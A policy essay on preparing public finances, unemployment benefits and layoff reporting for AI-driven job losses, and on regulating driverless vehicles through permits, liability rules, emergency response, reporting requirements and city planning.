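Public budgets depend heavily on taxes on pay. An unmarried clerk earning $50,000 at an insurance company generates roughly $11,500 a year in federal income and payroll taxes, counting the employer's share. If AI does the work for $10,000 and the insurer keeps the savings as profit, the 21 percent corporate tax brings in about $9,200, which replaces most of the loss. If competition forces the insurer to cut its premiums instead, the government gets none of this. It may recover part of the money when customers spend their savings elsewhere, but it may also be paying the clerk unemployment benefits in the meantime.

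CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes several taxes that members of Congress have proposed. Senator Mark Kelly's bill combines a 50 percent tax on excess profits, a 5 percent tax on digital advertising revenue and a tax on AI use. A bill by Representative Greg Casar and colleagues would tax AI companies on the tokens their models process, at a rate that rises with unemployment.

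Tokens are a poor thing to tax because the number AI agents use has probably been growing much faster than the work they do. A profits tax is tied more closely to the money companies make from AI, though it raises little from AI companies that are still making losses. If the tax rate were linked to unemployment, a recession that AI didn't cause would also raise the tax on AI.

### Reporting AI layoffs

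Some states have started asking employers whether AI caused their layoffs. New York added the question to its layoff notices in 2025, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer cited AI in the first year. Nationally, companies blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. New York employers may have read the question narrowly or avoided it. An employment lawyer told Giella that the checkbox would reveal little without clear guidance.

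California's law requires more detail. If AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, the employer must give the number of jobs affected, the work to be automated and the type of technology, and must label the notice a technology displacement. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the law because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Connecticut's rules on AI layoffs took effect in October.

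Congress has considered similar rules but passed none. *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025) describes a bill that would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, a House draft from June 2026 would require employers to estimate what percentage of their job losses are due to AI. It would also give the department 300 days to explain how to judge AI's role.

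The main gap in these notices is their coverage, which better wording will not fix. California requires them for layoffs of at least 50 people at sites with 75 or more workers. An insurer that stops replacing clerks who leave does not have to file one, and neither does a company that replaces its call center contractor with software. The totals will therefore miss the drop in hiring. They can confirm that AI is displacing workers, but low totals are not evidence that it isn't.

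### Triggers

A trigger is a measured value, agreed in advance, at which a prepared policy starts. It lets a legislature settle the details early and pay for most of the help only if it is needed. The law must specify what to measure, what level starts the policy and who certifies the figure.

The existing triggers for longer unemployment benefits often fire late. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, note that national unemployment did not reach the 6.5 percent threshold until October 2008, ten months into the recession. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a trigger based on a rise in unemployment, which fires when the three-month average rate is half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous year. A plan from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2025) would start extra benefits at that point, or when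 the three-month average in a state or nationwide reached 5.5 percent.

When Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated 18 designs for unemployment benefit triggers over the years 2001 to 2015, early triggers had the drawback of paying more of their benefits while jobs were still fairly easy to find. Triggers based on state data often gave false alarms, because early estimates of state unemployment are unreliable. A national trigger works better in most of these cases.

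But a national trigger could easily miss the automation of office work. The American labor force is about 170 million people, so a half-point rise in the unemployment rate means 850,000 more people unemployed. If a million clerks lost their jobs to AI every year and each took six months to find another, the rate would rise by only 0.3 points. The effect of driverless vehicles would be smaller still, even at its peak.

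A trigger for clerks should therefore be based on employment in their own occupation, such as a 10 percent fall in a year. How soon it responds depends heavily on the data used. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures employment in detailed occupations as of May each year and publishes the results about 11 months later. If clerical employment began falling by 25 percent a year just after a survey, the published figures would not show it for almost two years, by which time about 40 percent of the jobs would be gone. Monthly payroll data could show a 10 percent fall within about six months.

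The payroll company ADP and Stanford researchers already track 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations this way (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). That sample should contain about 7,000 claims clerks, enough for a national figure but not for most states. A private company could also change its data or stop sharing them, so a public agency should certify the result and have a second source ready.

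Exposure scores would make a poor trigger. Lichtenberg describes an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which found that five measures of exposure disagreed most about the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. Employers' statements about AI would be no better, as New York's empty notices suggest. A trigger based on falling employment has the advantage that nobody needs to prove what caused the fall.

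A state could use different triggers for different measures. It could hire trainers when AI was settling, say, a fifth of insurance claims on its own, and start paying extra benefits only when employment fell. The first trigger would sometimes be a false alarm, but in the earlier example that costs $6 million a year, far less than acting late.

Automatic triggers remain controversial. AEI argues that they would have greatly increased federal benefits in the last two major downturns, while Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that they could have added almost nothing to what Congress actually spent. Both can be right, because the cost depends on how generous the formula is. Congress targeted its extensions fairly well, but it let emergency benefits lapse seven times between 2002 and 2012, a serious problem for people who needed the money for that month's rent.

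### The July 2026 statement and its critics

In July 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a statement saying that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists 16 Nobel laureates among more than 200 original signatories. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. Within days the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

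The statement called for work to understand AI's economic effects and for institutions to "steer" AI toward complementing people, but named no policies. Korinek argued for acting early, saying that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". That is true of measures that take a long time to set up, but it isn't enough to decide which of them are worth the money.

The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, refused to sign. His Noahpinion post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* argues that inventors cannot tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or make them more valuable, and that a government panel would do no better. For example, AI researchers expected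 radiologists to disappear, but demand for them rose. Smith also notes that employment rates for young and prime-age adults are about the same as before ChatGPT, and concludes that doing nothing about the economic effects may be right.

Smith and Cochrane have a strong case against steering AI itself. A rule that slowed claims software to protect clerks would raise the cost of insurance for everyone, and the government might slow the wrong software. Their case is much weaker against preparing the benefit system, which does not require predicting what AI will do. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues on these grounds for ordinary unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and responds to many kinds of shock. Even if AI never causes mass layoffs, better benefit software and faster payments will be useful in the next recession, so the example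 above overstates the cost of preparing early.

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that unemployment insurance was designed to replace lost income temporarily, not to carry workers through a major change in the economy. Wyden's bill would extend benefits to 52 weeks, but only once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Even then, a clerk training as a nurse would run out of benefits at least a year before qualifying.

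## Preparing roads, law and emergency services for driverless vehicles

Laws partly determine when driverless vehicles arrive. A government has to settle who may run them, who is responsible for their mistakes, how police and firefighters deal with one that blocks a road, and what its operator must report. A service needs permission before its first ride. Its effects on streets and budgets come later, because it takes up little road space until it has thousands of cars.

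### Permission in California and Texas

California makes companies test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to charge passengers. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their vehicles and procedures are safe.

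Texas relies mostly on companies to vouch for their own vehicles. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the state must approve any company that declares in writing that its vehicles are insured and can obey traffic law, stop safely after a failure and record data. The company must also give the state police a plan for emergency crews. Cities may not add rules. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, approval is free and never expires, and the state is unlikely to intervene unless a vehicle's driving has caused serious injury or probably will.

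California's required mileage causes little delay. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day finish a stage in 25 days, and twenty trucks that each drive 500 miles a day finish one in 50. Writing the rules took far longer, between eight and 13 years depending on the starting date, according to a lawyer quoted in FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* Companies could not test heavy driverless trucks in the state until April 2026. The Teamsters union then sued to have the truck rules repealed. Days later, the truck companies Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits, according to Popa (2026), *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

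A state's penalties for driverless car companies can affect adoption as much as its permit requirements. Until this year, California could only suspend or revoke a permit. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the state revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never ran driverless cars in California again, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. The state can now restrict a company's fleet size, hours or territory instead. Forecasters should expect more small interruptions in California and fewer complete exits.

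### Federal rules and cars without steering wheels

American states decide who may operate a driverless vehicle, while federal standards cover how manufacturers build it. Many of those standards were written for a driver who needs mirrors and pedals. Vehicles that do not comply need an exemption, and each exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel, received a two-year exemption from federal rules in July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox had been giving free rides since 2025, so the rules delayed paid rides by about a year but did not keep its cars off the road.

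Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard, although the car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and did not ask for an exemption. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the regulator opened an inquiry into that certification on the day the Cybercab entered service. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxis sans volant* (2026) reports that Texas had 463 Cybercabs on its register by late October.

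If Tesla lost and had to use the exemption, it could add up to 10,000 Cybercabs between 2027 and 2030. At today's rides per car, 10,000 would provide slightly under 2 percent of American ride-hailing. But Tesla could keep expanding with its Model Y, which has ordinary controls, so losing would probably raise its costs more than it slowed its growth. The limit may also disappear, because NHTSA is rewriting the standards one by one and expects that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary.

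Congress is moving more slowly. The SELF DRIVE Act, which would raise the limit to 90,000 vehicles, passed a House subcommittee by one vote in February, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). A highway bill with the first national rules for driverless trucks passed its committee 62–2 in May but never reached the full House. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will extend the current law and return to the subject in 2027. The bill would then give the Transportation Department two years to write a safety standard, so a national standard for trucks is unlikely before 2029.

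One of the biggest legal obstacles for driverless trucks was a federal rule that did not mention automation but required warning signs on the road around a broken-down truck, which only a person could put there, according to Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026). Aurora and Waymo asked for a waiver in 2023 and went to court after they were refused. In October 2025, Aurora won a limited waiver that it had to renew every three months. This fall, federal regulators began allowing driverless trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. The change took about three years and did not need Congress.

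### Britain and China

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but much of the detail is still to come. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the government still had a further consultation to hold in late September and that the industry expects broader deployment from 2027.

Britain opened a permit scheme for driverless passenger services early, in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service, from Uber and the British company Wayve, did not use it (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Its cars have ordinary minicab licenses, which require a qualified driver who remains responsible for the car. To remove the driver, the companies will need a permit from a national agency and the consent of Transport for London, and either body can delay that step. A forecaster who counted this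 launch as the start of driverless service in London would date it too early.

In China, robotaxi companies need permission from each city, and the rules vary locally, as they do for the Level 3 pilots. A city whose government wants robotaxis, such as Shenzhen, can therefore get them very early, and their arrival there is weak evidence of when the rest of the country will have them.

### Tickets, crashes and insurance

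Police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because under state law there was no one to give it to (Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*). Since July 2026, officers can issue a notice to the company, which has 72 hours to pass it on to the state, or 24 if the driving was dangerous. The notice carries no set penalty, and police need not send the state a copy, so enforcement depends partly on companies reporting themselves. Texas has lighter permit rules but is firmer on violations, because the company gets the ticket. But a fine will mean little to a company of Waymo's size, and the number of violations per million miles would be more useful to a regulator than the money.

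Liability for injuries is less settled. The American truck bill would give manufacturers the duties of a human driver but leave courts to decide who pays after a crash, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. A victim might then have to prove a defect in the software, which is much harder than proving that a driver ran a red light. Britain has avoided this since 2018 by making the vehicle's insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Shenzhen's rules similarly make the owner or operator pay first. Paying the victim first is better because an injured cyclist should not have to find out whether a sensor or a software update caused the crash.

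Texas requires robotaxis to carry the same insurance as ride-hailing drivers. Insurers need access to the vehicle's data to determine whether the system or a person was driving. Unclear liability has not stopped robotaxi companies, which can afford lawyers and large policies. It is more likely to delay private driverless cars, because buyers will want to know whether they could be sued for a crash while they were asleep.

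### Stalled robotaxis and the San Francisco blackout

In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to refuse Waymo permission to run a commercial service citywide. The authority cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, some for minutes, others for hours, often downtown or on transit routes. That August, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck.

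The largest documented stoppage happened on December 20, 2025, when a power failure knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

Waymo explained afterward that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm, and that the requests had piled up. An example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 robotaxis are on the road with 19 assistants, roughly the ratio of one to 43 that Waymo has reported. At an average of 15 miles per hour and the usual rate of requests in California, the fleet needs help about once a minute. If a blackout makes every moving car ask once in ten minutes, and each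 answer takes a minute, 80 requests arrive per minute and staff can answer 19. Stopped cars accumulate until only 190 are still moving, since 190 cars make 19 requests a minute. The other 610 wait for an average of

610 / 19 ≈ 32 minutes.

Preventing the queue would take either 80 assistants or, with no extra staff, software that needed help a tenth as often. Waymo chose to update its cars' software to handle blackouts better.

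California now requires driverless vehicle companies to provide a dedicated emergency line, and staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Local officials can also electronically declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Each company must tell emergency crews how to approach a car, switch off its automation and move it. NHTSA has proposed standards for optional cyan lamps that would show when a vehicle is driving itself, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

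Rules on remote staff vary more. California requires training and a driver's license but accepts foreign licenses, so assistants can work abroad. The federal truck bill would require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a commercial license. *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a bill that would let Washington, DC set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. A maximum response time is a better rule than a ratio, because one assistant for 43 cars was plenty on an ordinary day and far too few in the blackout. Regulators should test response times with a simulated outage in which every car needs help at once.

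### Reports an authority needs

Before the new rules, California's motor vehicle department learned about stalled driverless cars from social media and the news. Companies must now report total miles, crashes, system failures and "immobilizations", including how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The state no longer collects disengagement counts, which were a poor measure of safety.

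The new definition of an immobilization has a serious gap because it counts a stop only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. In the blackout, the cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depots, so a similar event today might produce very few reports. A city should ask for a report of every stop in a traffic lane that lasts more than two minutes, however it ends.

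Crash reports are of limited use without mileage data, as the attempts to judge Tesla's record showed. A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would require companies to report their commercial miles every quarter, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). The version introduced in February would require reports only of more serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag deploys or a vehicle is towed, and would bar states from requiring the same data (FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026)). Researchers would lose data on many of the minor crashes that made the insurance institute's independent study of Waymo possible.

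Texas asks companies to keep their applications up to date but does not require regular mileage or stoppage reports as a condition of approval. A Texas city that wants to know how often robotaxis block its streets has to count its own emergency calls.

### Streets and city budgets

Robotaxis need curb space for picking up and dropping off passengers more than they need parking. A space that one parked car occupies for two hours could serve 40 three-minute pickups. Cities can convert parking spaces to loading zones with paint and signs, and delivery vans will use the zones even if robotaxis never arrive.

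Robotaxis could worsen congestion, because almost half of Waymo's miles in California have no rider aboard. If 30 people left a bus and each took a robotaxi, the cars would drive about 58 miles for every mile the bus had covered. A fee for each mile without a passenger would discourage empty driving, and a city can start with a low fee and raise it as the fleet grows. Protecting bus service also matters, because a transit agency that loses riders may cut routes that other people depend on.

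Robotaxis let blind people travel without depending on a driver, but they leave wheelchair users with nobody to unfold a ramp. The Washington bill would set companies a deadline for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) treats accessibility as one of the criteria for consent, which gives a city more leverage than requesting changes after a company has bought its fleet.

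Most robotaxis are electric, so their operators pay no fuel tax. The driver of a gasoline car that gets 25 miles per gallon pays about 0.7 cents a mile in federal fuel tax. At that rate, if driverless services provide 9 percent of ride-hailing in 2030, the lost revenue would be only about $27 million a year. If half of all American miles were electric and driverless, the loss would be around $12 billion a year. Streetsblog USA's *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (2026) reports that fuel taxes already fall short of federal highway spending. Electric cars with drivers will widen that gap before driverless cars do. These are reasons to design a mileage charge now, and they have little to do with automation.

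Parking revenue should also fall slowly. Even on very fast assumptions, driverless cars would not make up half the cars on the road until late 2043, so a garage that opens in 2028 should have about 15 years of strong demand. Level floors would make the garage easier to convert later.

| Step | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency line, crew training and ticket rules** | Before the first service | One stalled car can block a fire engine |
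| **Backup power for important traffic signals** | Now | Human drivers need working signals too |
| **Loading zones** | Now | Delivery vans and taxis already need them |
| **Mileage reports** | Before the first service | Nobody can reconstruct missing data later |
| **Large cuts to planned parking** | When parking receipts fall | Most cars will have drivers for many years |
| **Special lanes** | When driverless vehicles approach the lane's share of traffic | Today's robotaxis do not need them |

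Reserving one lane of a three-lane road for driverless vehicles takes a third of its space. If robotaxis provide 9 percent of ride-hailing in 2030 and ride-hailing makes up 5 percent of traffic, robotaxis would make up about half a percent of traffic. Building such lanes now would slow nearly everyone to benefit very few vehicles.

### Bans and driver mandates

Unions have led much of the opposition to driverless vehicles. The Teamsters want California to repeal its driverless truck rules, and London's GMB union has asked how drivers will retrain if they lose their jobs. Opponents also argue that the vehicles are unproven, that they get in the way of emergency crews, and that the public never agreed to share the road with them. In a 2026 poll by a road safety group, 81 percent of Americans were concerned about driverless cars and 85 percent about driverless trucks.

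A law that requires a driver in every vehicle has nearly the same effect as a ban, because the company must pay for both the automation and the driver's wages. The safety case for such a law is strong for heavy trucks or driving in snow, where there is little evidence on how safe driverless vehicles are, but weak for robotaxis on city streets like those where Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Keeping people at the wheel on those streets would mean more injuries, and helping drivers directly would protect their incomes at a lower cost.

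Narrower limits are easier to defend. The federal truck bill would require a person aboard when the load is hazardous or the passengers are mainly children (Mondaq, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). The Washington bill would cap each operator at 200 vehicles, enough for about 4,800 rides a day. Such a cap gives a city time to find problems, but it should rise automatically if a company meets set targets for crashes and stoppages. Otherwise it could become permanent through neglect.

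Rules may also make driverless vehicles more acceptable. In the same poll, 61 percent said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Without public trust, one terrible crash could lead a large state to require human drivers again. California alone provides more than half of Waymo's rides, so a driver mandate there could immediately undo more than a year of national growth. The SELF DRIVE Act would prevent this by barring states from prohibiting the technology, but it would also take away a state's strongest response if a company's cars proved dangerous.
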